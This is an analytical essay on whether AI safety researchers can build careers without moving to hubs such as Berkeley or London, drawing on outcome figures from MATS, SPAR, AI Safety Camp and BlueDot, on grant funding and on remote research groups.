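Ryan Kidd, now the chief executive of MATS, gave newer figures in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that 80% of the programme's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some of these were independent researchers on grants. That month MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and that roughly half of its fellows were international. Many of the international fellows must have had to find a visa or go home when the programme ended, so data on their outcomes by place of residence would be especially useful.

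The 80% figure may be more reliable than the similar survey result. In 2024 MATS said it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the newer figure comes from that search, it depends much less on who chose to answer the survey. Public career profiles often list a city as well as an employer, so the same search could have recorded locations with little extra work.

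Another alumni survey took place in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, one page of an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, reports that it had 123 respondents and gives outcomes for 106 of them. The page has separate rows for people who did an extension but no column for location.

The survey table in *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is hard to trust. Its rows add up to about 95% of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, but the written takeaways on the same page put 50–80% or more at AI safety organisations. The table also lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension as working at frontier labs, although in December 2024 MATS knew of only one person from that cohort who had joined one. Labs could have hired all four by the following autumn, but an error in the table seems more likely. The analysis's front page treats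 the survey as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The official 80% is a better guide to how many alumni stay in the field.

### What fellows can take home

In a 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them progress through hiring rounds. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, at 49%, followed by credentials that employers could recognise, at 38%. Only 8% thought it had not helped.

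The 2025 survey had a similar order. *Where do MATS alumni go?* counts 32 mentions of increased skills, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections, 21 of a mentor's reference and 13 of one-to-one support from staff. The takeaways again conflict with the table by putting connections and the résumé ahead of skills. The author may have been combining résumé, connections and references, which total 75 mentions.

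A fellow who goes home afterwards, as Mateus does to Recife, keeps the skills, the résumé line and the reference. Together these account for 83 of the 126 mentions in the 2025 table, or about two-thirds, which gives some support for a short visit as an alternative to moving. That support is limited because the respondents include people who stayed in a hub afterwards, and they may have needed to be there to turn a good reference into a job.

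Connections are less certain to last. In 2024, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made no connections of the kinds MATS asked about. Some of these relationships can survive distance. One alumnus had been in regular research discussions with their mentor for almost two years, and another still received requests to comment on drafts. Others depended on being nearby. One respondent had joined the LISA office through MATS and met many more people there, and another doubted that they could have developed their ideas so well outside Berkeley. Alumni also valued their peers slightly more than their mentors, with 82% calling peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, against 72% for mentorship. Weekly calls with a mentor are easier to keep up from a distance than the contact that comes from sharing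 an office and a house with other fellows.

A reference may matter more to someone who goes home than to someone who stays. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that candidates need a strong piece of finished work, technical ability and references from people employers trust. Mateus can't earn employers' trust in person, as Colette can, so he has to rely on his mentor to vouch for him.

Jana has the same problem earlier, when she applies to MATS. *MATS fellow selection* found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the type of reference most strongly associated with selection. Such a reference was only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings of their fellows, and other information in the application mostly accounted for that association.

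Completing MATS doesn't remove the constraints that keep people away from hubs. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had spent years applying to any AI safety job "that work[s] with my constraints" and found living on short-term grants too stressful. The alumnus didn't say what the constraints were. Among all respondents, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators and 39% from job recommendations. Alumni outside the hubs may need this help more, but the published figures don't separate them from other alumni.

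It is also unclear how much of the alumni's success MATS caused. Kidd has argued that the right counterfactual is a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a hub and hopes that a mentor will answer their emails. If so, the fellow would have spent time in a hub either way, and the benefit of MATS comes from its mentoring, selection and reputation. That benefit can't be used to estimate how much moving helps. The programme might make a larger difference for someone who would otherwise have stayed in Recife without a mentor, and part of that difference would come from being in Berkeley.

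MATS has also become much harder to enter. In a discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author, who helps to run MATS, put the programme's acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. People selected this strictly might do well without the programme, wherever they lived. The author suggested following the participants of several programmes over time, and expected those of SPAR, which is remote, to have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows. But SPAR had accepted about three times as many people as MATS in its latest round, paid no stipends and allowed part-time work, so distance from a hub may explain little of any gap.

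## What is known about alumni of online programmes

Jana could take part in SPAR, AI Safety Camp or a BlueDot course without leaving Brno. If many people build careers in AI safety without moving, some of them should be among the alumni of these programmes. The organisers of all three have published figures on what became of participants, but none of the figures show where alumni live now. The programmes also admit people who already live in London or Berkeley, so taking part online doesn't mean living outside a hub.

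### SPAR and the 80 hires

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches part-time participants with research mentors for about three months. Its autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, according to Kairos, which runs it. Those countries are where mentees were during the round, and some mentees may have moved to a hub such as London soon afterwards.

SPAR has grown quickly. SPAR (2025) reported just over 160 researchers in the spring 2025 round, and Kairos later mentioned more than 400 mentees per round in a job advert. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Past participants have published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, kept working with their mentors and found part-time and full-time safety jobs, but SPAR doesn't say how many did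 each.

The closest thing to a count comes from a 2026 retrospective in which Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent went through the programmes' records and searched for people who now had such jobs. Staff then checked that each job it found was real and that the employer was "mission-aligned". These checks removed people the agent had included by mistake but didn't recover anyone it had missed, which is one reason to accept Kairos' description of the count as conservative.

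The count may also miss people who succeed away from the hubs, because Kairos set what it calls a relatively high bar for employers. It might leave out a former mentee who lectures in Warsaw and publishes safety papers, but it would include one who joins a well-known group in Berkeley.

Kairos' figure of 80 placements is not enough to calculate a placement rate for SPAR. It covers all of Kairos' programmes, including Pathfinder, which supports the organisers of university groups, and Kairos did not say how many of the 80 had done SPAR. It also gave no total number of participants. Recent round sizes suggest that SPAR had trained roughly 1,000 people by then. On that estimate, the rate would be 7% if 70 of the 80 had done SPAR and 2% if 20 had. The 1,000 would also include people from the latest rounds, who had had only a few months to find a job.

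Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their careers mainly to its programmes. It points out that many had no contact with any other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after they take part. But someone who attended only SPAR might have joined another programme if SPAR had turned them down.

Kairos also thinks its most promising participants now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. For SPAR, "most promising" means roughly the top tenth, so the estimate is little help in judging how long the rest take.

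### First publications after AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project and write up the results. It says in its funding appeals that it supports researchers outside the Bay Area and London. Its first three camps, in 2018 and 2019, met in Gran Canaria, near Prague and in Madrid. The fourth, planned for Toronto in May 2020, moved online, and every camp from then until the tenth in 2025 was online except the seventh, a small invitation-only event near Prague.

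The organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp's impact. Arb disclosed this at the top of its report, but it had a second conflict of interest because one of its co-founders, Gavin Leech, is an alumnus of the camp. He answered the survey for the assessment, and Arb named him as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. The camp's list of alumni careers includes two founders of Arb. Arb published the counts behind its estimate, so readers can at least check the arithmetic.

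Arb looked up 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, which were all held online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and any follow-on work. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have started publishing on safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

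Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of the 249 (about 10%) replied. Four thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight thought it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the rate among all participants would be 1.6%. Arb gave more weight to the 7.9% and estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of future participants would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

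Eight people out of 101 is 7.9%, but with numbers this small, chance alone could produce that result from an underlying rate anywhere between about 4% and 15%. The number of participants is also uncertain, since AI Safety Camp recorded 104 people accepted to the three camps and only 91 who joined. Using 91 would raise the rate to 8.8%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in deciding whose career the camp had altered.

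One advantage of using first publication as a measure for people outside hubs is that a paper written in Brno counts as much as one written in Berkeley. But a publication doesn't show that its author has a paid job, and the measure misses people whose employers don't publish.

Arb didn't report where the 101 lived, but the affiliations of the four alumni it described as typical or outstanding give some indication. Leech was a PhD student at Bristol, and Alex Mallen was at EleutherAI, a research group that works largely online. Lucius Bushnaq was at Apollo Research, in London, and Fabien Roger was at Redwood Research, in Berkeley. So at least some alumni of the camp, which exists partly to serve researchers outside the hubs, go on to work for employers inside them. AI Safety Camp's organisers know of two alumni who co-founded Apollo and four who took jobs there, but they had not done a comprehensive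 survey.

The organisers expected the evaluation to compare the online camps with the in-person ones. Arb surveyed participants from both but didn't report their answers separately, and it searched for publications only from the online camps, partly to reduce variation from location and organisation. The comparison would have been unusually useful because none of the in-person camps took place in a hub, so it could have shown whether meeting face to face helps people who aren't near the main employers. But it would have been small, with 75 people at the first three camps and 91 at the next three. By the formula used above for MATS, with a success rate of about 8%, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more.

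The camp's feedback forms suggest that help from people outside one's own team may be harder to get online. Participants rated how likely they were to ask for help from a teammate and from someone on another team. The average for teammates stayed between 4.0 and 4.3, apparently out of 5, in every online camp from the fourth to the ninth, while the average for people on other teams fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The camps also grew from 24 people to 122 over that time, so size may explain the fall as well as the online format does. The forms for the in-person camps didn't include these questions.

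### Why BlueDot claims 20 of its 105 new entrants

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. In 2022 it received 450 applications for a course on alignment and offered places to 342 people. From their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, it judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. It later searched online for signs that each person was doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent out an alumni survey in January 2024. By then, 123 of the 342 (36%) were working roughly full-time on safety.

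The 342 are people who received an offer. In 2022, BlueDot did not know who attended each session or did the reading, so the 123 could include someone who missed most of the course but still found a safety job.

BlueDot divided the increase of 105 according to what people had written when they applied. Eighty-five had wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better, but it doesn't count them as extra entrants. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their applications with their survey answers and what they had done since, and concluded that most would not have been in the field without the course. In its closing summary, however, BlueDot counts all 20, who make up 6% of the people offered a place.

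The gap between 105 and 20 is large because people who apply for an alignment course are often already trying to enter the field. It was also a good time to enter, since by McAleese's estimate the field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. A before-and-after count treats all their progress as an effect of the course, including progress they would have made through other courses, personal contacts or persistence.

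The figure of 20 could be too low or too high. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course, since many tentative career plans come to nothing. And some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It would help to know how many of the 108 applicants who received no offer were working on safety in 2024. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them had found safety jobs, the course would look much less important.

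BlueDot Impact reports on its current website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months and that it has more than 10,000 alumni, but it doesn't explain how it checked the roles. If the rate applied to all 10,000, that would be 2,500 roles, more than twice McAleese's estimate for the whole field. The claim must therefore cover only some graduates or a much wider range of jobs, perhaps including biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches.

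### From an online programme to a hub

Many people use online programmes as a step towards in-person ones. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job, including 218 from MATS. SPAR and AI Safety Camp were not among the nine, but they appear in the data when a fellow listed them. Thirteen people had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS.

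These links count moves in both directions. But 33 of the MATS profiles listed another fellowship before MATS and only 15 listed one after, so most of the 13 probably did SPAR first. MATS advises applicants to gain research experience in programmes such as SPAR.

Someone who goes from SPAR to MATS normally spends at least ten weeks in Berkeley or London. If they later find a job, SPAR can truthfully say that an alumnus of its remote programme now works in AI safety, and MATS can also count them as a success. They have spent as much time in a hub as Mateus did, and may have stayed on afterwards. Researchers who study online alumni without asking about later programmes would mistake some of these people for evidence that one can do without hubs.

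It is unclear how much an online programme improves the chance of getting into MATS. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), part of the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each of 2,203 applicants had listed. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors had ranked had a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% by chance. An error in the application form made the answers about specific programmes unreliable, so the analysis can't isolate SPAR. A finished paper or a good reference from a SPAR mentor could still matter much more than listing one more activity.

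The LinkedIn data have serious limits. The 13 people make up 6% of the MATS profiles, but this doesn't show what share of SPAR alumni reach MATS. The author estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, and a reader noted that MATS claims 446 alumni, about twice the number found. The reader suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention MATS. Fellows also tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, so the true number who passed through SPAR is probably higher.

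The same project produced a rough estimate that 80% of alumni of the nine fellowships still worked in AI safety. The author made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and calls it directional. The published results don't include locations, but LinkedIn profiles often do. The author offers the data to researchers on request, so they could check how many of the 647 alumni now list London or the Bay Area.

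### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Programme | People counted | Check on outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Participants in all Kairos programmes, total not given | Automated search, then manual screening | About 80 in full-time jobs at core safety organisations |
| AI Safety Camp | 101 people from three online camps | Search of publication histories | 21 first publications, including 8 plausible changes of career |
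| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 people offered a place | Online profiles and a survey | 123 working roughly full-time on safety, 20 of them credited to the course |

BlueDot's 6% is its closest equivalent to AI Safety Camp's 8%, which includes only people whose careers the camp may have changed. BlueDot's 36% is a broader measure that includes everyone working on safety.

Even the 6% and the 8% are based on different criteria. BlueDot excluded people who already wanted a safety career, while Arb excluded people who already had relevant research experience. Arb acknowledged that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, so some or most of Arb's eight might not have counted under BlueDot's rule.

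The programmes also differ in how selective they are. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022, and camps 4 to 6 accepted 34%. MATS, which reports that about 80% of its alumni work in the field, accepted 4.3% in summer 2025. Its fellows also receive far more training. A whole BlueDot course now takes 25 to 40 hours, no more than one week at MATS. If MATS alumni do better than BlueDot's, the reason could be selection, the amount of training, the stipend, the mentor or the time in Berkeley, and the published percentages are not enough to separate these effects.

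### Kairos' case for short workshops

Kairos also runs the Global Challenges Project, a series of three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. After taking it over, Kairos concluded that short in-person workshops are among the most effective ways to bring people into the field. It considers them the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to switch to it full-time. That would suggest that online programmes lack something important, and the view carries some weight because Kairos runs both online and in-person programmes.

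Kairos gives no figures to support this claim. When Topaz announced the takeover on Kairos' behalf, Topaz wrote that the workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that their impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude of SPAR's". Taken literally, that means a workshop could have anywhere from a tenth of SPAR's effect to ten times as much. Kairos may have learned more since then, but it was also expanding the workshops and hiring people to run them when it made the stronger claim.

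The workshops could look more effective than they are, because people who are about to change careers may be especially keen to spend three days with others doing the same. For example, a physicist in Leeds might finish a SPAR project in May, decide in August to change careers, attend a workshop in September and start a safety job in November. The workshop would appear to have prompted the career change, even though the physicist had decided on it a month earlier.

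Kairos could test this by choosing at random among equally strong applicants whenever a workshop is oversubscribed, then tracking both those admitted and those turned away. It planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. If 180 people attended, 180 missed out, and about 20% of them moved into full-time safety work, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the two groups.

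If the workshops work as well as Kairos thinks, that is a stronger argument for travelling than for relocating. Of the six workshops that the Global Challenges Project (2024) planned for 2025, three were in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. Students from South America could ask for help with travel costs for the January workshop in Boston, which ran from Friday to Monday.

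## Independent research, grants and remote research groups

Jana could also do safety research from Brno without taking a job at a well-known safety organisation. She would need money to live on and people willing to criticise her work. The table compares the usual arrangements, and its last column draws on individual cases.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How long it lasts | Who gives feedback | What may follow |
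|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | A fund or a single donor | Often three months to a year, sometimes renewed | Whoever the researcher can find | A job, another grant or a return to the old career |
| University post | The university, sometimes with a grant on top | Several years for a PhD, longer for a permanent post | A supervisor and colleagues | Another academic post or a job at a safety organisation |
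| Remote-first organisation | The organisation's donors or customers | As long as the organisation has money | Colleagues, online | A post elsewhere |
| Volunteer group | Nobody, though donors may supply computing | As long as the volunteer has time | Other members, often in public | A paid post in the group or outside it |

### What a personal grant pays

Until August 2026, the obvious place to apply for a grant was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which accepted applications from individuals all year round. EA Funds, which ran it, reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000, including grants to organisations.

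Individual stipends varied widely. The LTFF grants below are listed in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the last row comes from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund is a funding website that gives experts, called regrantors, budgets for projects they choose.

| Purpose | Funder | Period | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | LTFF, 2022 | 6 months | $15,000 | $2,500 |
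| Overview of alignment research | LTFF, 2022 | 6 months | $70,000 | $11,700 |
| Dataset and tool for alignment researchers | LTFF, 2022 | 3 months | $22,000 | $7,300 |
| Alexander Turner's research on how AI systems form values | LTFF, 2023 | 1 year | $220,000 | $18,300 |
| Career change into safety research | Manifund, 2025 | 3 months | $32,000 | $10,700 |

Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who evaluated Turner's grant, usually started from what the person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He also thought that self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. The result depends heavily on which location's industry salary is used. Taking off 30% leaves $140,000 from a $200,000 salary in San Francisco but $35,000 from a $50,000 salary in Brno. Another LTFF manager, in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), gave about $100,000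 a year as typical.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports people who want to enter the field through its *Career development and transition funding*, which is open to applicants in any country. Its examples include three to six months of independent study and a year's sabbatical for a professor in a technical field. Applicants send two statements of up to 250 words, a budget and a CV, and any interview is by video.

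Manifund's grants are usually smaller. Its regrantors made 146 grants between spring 2025 and June 2026, averaging about $14,000. One regrantor gave $502 to help a researcher travel from China to a conference on AI control, and $500 to get someone to an effective altruism conference in New York. These two sums are too small to live on, but they can pay for a few days with people the researcher would otherwise know only online.

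### Renewal and what comes after a grant

Some people have lived on grants for years. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that LTFF had supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. That adds up to $160,000, but no single grant covered more than six months. Turner received three LTFF grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022 before the fund approved the much larger grant.

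Renewal also depends on how much money the funder has. LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19.3% over the next 11 months. Its managers had raised their standard at the end of 2022, when funding for the field shrank. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. A researcher could therefore lose support even if their work was as good as before.

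LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), explained that the managers had other work they considered more valuable and that many more funders had entered the field. He also listed grants to individuals among those that had created legal complications.

Individuals can still apply to LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough to support ten people for a year at LTFF's typical rate. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund projects together, planned to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. It also accepts applications from individuals and from organisations outside the United States.

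Grants rarely come with a supervisor. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by one of the fund's managers, admits that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor" and suggests that trainees would benefit from mentoring and an organisation around them. By then, LTFF was making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers and preferred people changing careers after some success elsewhere, such as Jana, or people with some safety training, such as Mateus. More than two-thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort applied to LTFF, and independent research was the most common outcome among the MATS extension fellows described earlier.

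For many, a grant is a bridge to a job or a degree. Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients:

- Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree at University College London and later joined AISI.
- Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships, worked at Epoch AI and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- Bryce Cai planned three to six months of introductory safety projects, but took an internship at SecureBio, which then hired him.
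- Cecil Abungu received one grant for a year of research on AI governance and another for a PhD at Cambridge. Alongside the PhD he works for a programme that builds up such research in Africa.

All four moved on to organisations or universities, as expected from a programme designed for career changes, and the funder presumably chose people for whom the grant had worked well. AISI and MIRI are based in hubs, so the grants may have helped some recipients move rather than stay where they were.

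### Where the grantees live

The public records can't show whether funders favour people in hubs. LTFF's published tables list only the recipient's name, the purpose, the amount and the date. Users of EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants from all its funds, can filter by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by place. Manifund's index lists only the date, regrantor, project and amount.

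A researcher could look up where each named recipient lived, but in LTFF's 2023–24 list, 25 grantees had asked for anonymity and another 13 had asked the fund not to publish their grants. Together these are equivalent to about a quarter of the 141 grants it paid. The list also omits rejected applicants, so even a researcher who had every recipient's address could not calculate acceptance rates by city.

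Funders' statements do not suggest a rule against people outside hubs. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million in 2025, initially asked for only a 300-word expression of interest and welcomed people new to the subject. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* named policy work in "important but currently neglected countries" as a gap the funder wanted to fill. Living outside a hub could be an advantage for that work.

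Parikh valued LTFF as a place where individuals could apply "without needing an introduction", and expected the new fund to offer much the same. Contacts can still matter, however, and Manifund's regrantors also seek out projects themselves. Neel Nanda asked Forethought, a research group, to apply and then gave it $200,000. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the team. Lyptus won one of the programme's largest grants despite its distance from London, but it helped that people Becker trusted knew its work.

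### University posts and two long careers outside the hubs

Jana already has a salary, colleagues and some time for research. She could work on AI safety without a grant from a safety funder, provided her department lets her choose her topics. LTFF also supplemented academic funding with smaller grants, including $11,579 towards two years of a PhD at Oxford and $45,000 for a safety project in an academic lab.

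Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how learning systems can be made safe, has combined grants, nonprofit work and a university affiliation. LTFF gave Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. Petillo introduced Kosoy in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* as an independent researcher supported by MIRI.

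According to MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy now leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER, and is a PhD student at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. The same research serves all three roles. The Technion affiliation suggests a career far from either hub, though where someone studies is weaker evidence of location than a stated home address.

Habryka recommended Kosoy's grant although he had engaged little with the research and found nobody else who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of the problem. Jana could build the same kind of evidence from Brno, but it might take her years.

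Steven Byrnes moved into AI safety research without leaving the Boston area. He worked there as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory, from 2015 to 2021. He has done safety research since March 2021, first on grants and now at Astera, a research organisation. In August 2026 he was still in Boston and publishing regularly. He wrote in a Manifund comment that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, and that he still relied on them for his research.

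Boston is outside the hubs as defined here, but it has major universities and some safety jobs. Byrnes had also worked for years as a professional physicist when he switched to AI safety. Careers like his show what is possible, but not how often it happens.

### EleutherAI, a research group that formed online

EleutherAI began in 2020 on Discord, a group messaging service, soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. According to EleutherAI, one message proposed giving "OpenAI a run for their money", and Leo Gao replied "this but unironically". The group welcomed contributors of any background or experience level.

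EleutherAI's volunteers trained language models and released them for anyone to use. One of the best known, GPT-NeoX-20B, took about a year, partly because a chip shortage delayed deliveries. When EleutherAI announced the model, it acknowledged that the volunteers had needed a supplier willing to provide the processors.

In 2023 the group became a nonprofit research institute, and 20 researchers could work for it full-time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that members had written 28 papers, trained dozens of models and released ten codebases in the previous 18 months. These figures cover all of the group's research, so its safety output was smaller.

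EleutherAI still works mainly through a public Discord server, where it makes little distinction between employees, volunteers and collaborators at other institutions. Its safety research covers deception and safeguards that still work after users retrain a downloadable model. It also runs an annual mentored programme, the Summer of Open AI Research. A newcomer in Recife can read the discussions, help with an experiment and get comments from full-time researchers, but has to earn a living some other way.

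Some early members went on to work in hubs. EleutherAI announced that Connor Leahy and his co-founder Sid had stepped down as leaders to concentrate on Conjecture, a London company. Gao became one of the first MATS mentors, who worked with fellows in a shared office in Berkeley. The 20 full-time researchers, by contrast, could take paid posts without moving because the institute's work was online. Sorting these people into movers and stayers would require knowing where each lived in 2020, since someone already in London could have joined Conjecture without moving.

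Paid jobs at remote groups can also be insecure. Apart Research, which helps people in more than 26 countries publish safety research, appealed on Manifund for urgent support because its funding ran out in June 2025. It raised $135,000 there, including $100,000 from one regrantor, Richard Ngo.

### Is remote talent going unused?

*Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* argues that funders and employers overlook able people who won't move. It says that recruiters and funders look for prestigious credentials or earlier safety research, which people with little money or many responsibilities often lack. These people also see little reason to do unpaid research when it could lead to so few remote jobs. More remote jobs would give them a reason to try, and judging applicants on work samples would make the good ones easier to recognise. Some might move later for a secure senior post.

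The author admitted to not knowing how many such people exist or how good they are, and based the argument mainly on the fact that many people never move. Two readers replied that the description fitted them "100%". SPAR's thousands of applications are stronger evidence of interest, but some came from people in hubs, and the total doesn't show how many applicants would become good researchers.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it gave a different explanation for unused talent, writing that the field has many programmes for finding and training people but too few organisations to employ them. If so, good researchers are underused in Berkeley as well as in Brno, and more online courses would mainly add to the number of people looking for jobs. New employers would help more, especially if they hired remotely or opened in places like Sydney.

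Grants let people start without an employer, but one reader of the essay thought most people find independent work much harder than working in a team. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF manager, agreed that working at an organisation is generally more productive. He recommended a $50,000 grant for Joseph Bloom's research on the inner workings of a small model, but also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. He supported the grant partly because the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one.

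Larsen's advice is a judgement from experience, and a simple count of papers could not confirm it, because organisations may hire the strongest applicants.

Smith's research allows a rough comparison on one topic. Smith and several collaborators used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding patterns in a model's internal activity that people can interpret. They published at about the same time as an Anthropic team doing similar work. Zhang considered the two efforts together among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's evidence was good enough for others to build on and the independent group's was not. Even if so, the gap may reflect Anthropic's greater computing power as much as the benefits of an office, and Smith wasn't working alone.

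Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had funded to work on sparse autoencoders. Since the company's interpretability jobs in March 2026 were all in San Francisco, someone who did equally good work from Recife might get an offer and have to turn it down.

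## Papers, collaboration and citations

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of citations to AI safety researchers inside and outside the hubs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counted safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences but left the analysis of citations to future work. Papers and citations might be a fairer measure than job offers of how researchers do outside a hub, because someone in Recife who has to turn down a post in San Francisco can still put a paper online for anyone to cite.

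### How to run the comparison

A study would have four steps:

1. Choose a set of AI safety papers.
2. Assign each author a place.
3. Adjust each paper's citations for its age, topic and venue.
4. Compare the papers from hubs with those from elsewhere.

Sources disagree about which papers count as AI safety. The conference count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by its title and abstract, and found 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, covers many more outlets. Its definition, in *How we define AI safety tools*, includes explainability, robustness and unwanted bias as well as alignment. The figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 English-language articles over the same six years, nearly a hundred times as many. Many of the people who wrote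 them probably don't think of themselves as safety researchers.

Citation databases also tend to leave out forum posts. Juric, Sandic and Brcic warned in *AI safety* (2020) that a considerable amount of interesting work in the field appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. The conference count includes only nine papers on AI control, although that topic has its own conference. Steven Byrnes, who works in Boston and relies on two forums for his research, could have many readers but few recorded citations.

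The second step usually relies on the employer an author lists. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts for a country if at least one author names an organisation there. But authors don't always live where their employer is. Greg, who works from Adelaide for a San Francisco company, would count as an author in San Francisco. If a paper Ifeoma wrote in Lagos comes out after her move and lists her new employer, it would count for London.

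Independent researchers may have no affiliation to look up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives an employer for nearly every writer, but lists Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, only as "Independent". Other authors list a programme. In the conference count, MATS led more safety papers than any other organisation, with 48, partly because the analysts credited fellowship programmes named only in the acknowledgments. A paper that Mateus finished in Recife could be one of the 48, and a search for MATS's address would then place him in Berkeley.

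Analysts' rules for handling multiple affiliations can also misrepresent where authors work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. If an author had several affiliations and one was on the study's list, the study used that one. This made sense for comparing companies with universities, but a study of location that used the same rule would count a Warsaw lecturer with a visiting post at Berkeley as a Berkeley author. The study also collected papers from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites because its database, OpenAlex, sometimes had few of them. Without that step, a comparison would miss papers from two of the most prominent employers in the hubs.

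We also need a rule for crediting joint papers. Suppose Jana and three Berkeley co-authors write a paper that gets 100 citations. ETO's method would credit each country with all 100. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors, which would give Jana 25. The first method hides any difference between co-authors, while the second makes Jana's share depend on the number of authors.

Adjusting for topic works only if the topics are narrow. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who writes about bias in AI, 10.5% of papers on graph-based fairness, which concerns data about networks, have first authors in China, compared with 1.3% of papers on general fairness. If one of these subjects attracts more citations, an analyst who treats them as a single topic will mistake a difference between topics for a difference between countries.

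Publication venue is harder to adjust for. Suppose researchers in hubs get more papers into NeurIPS because nearby colleagues comment on their drafts, and publication there then brings more citations. Comparing only NeurIPS papers would remove that advantage from the result, even though living in a hub caused it. A careful study would report the figures both with and without adjusting for venue.

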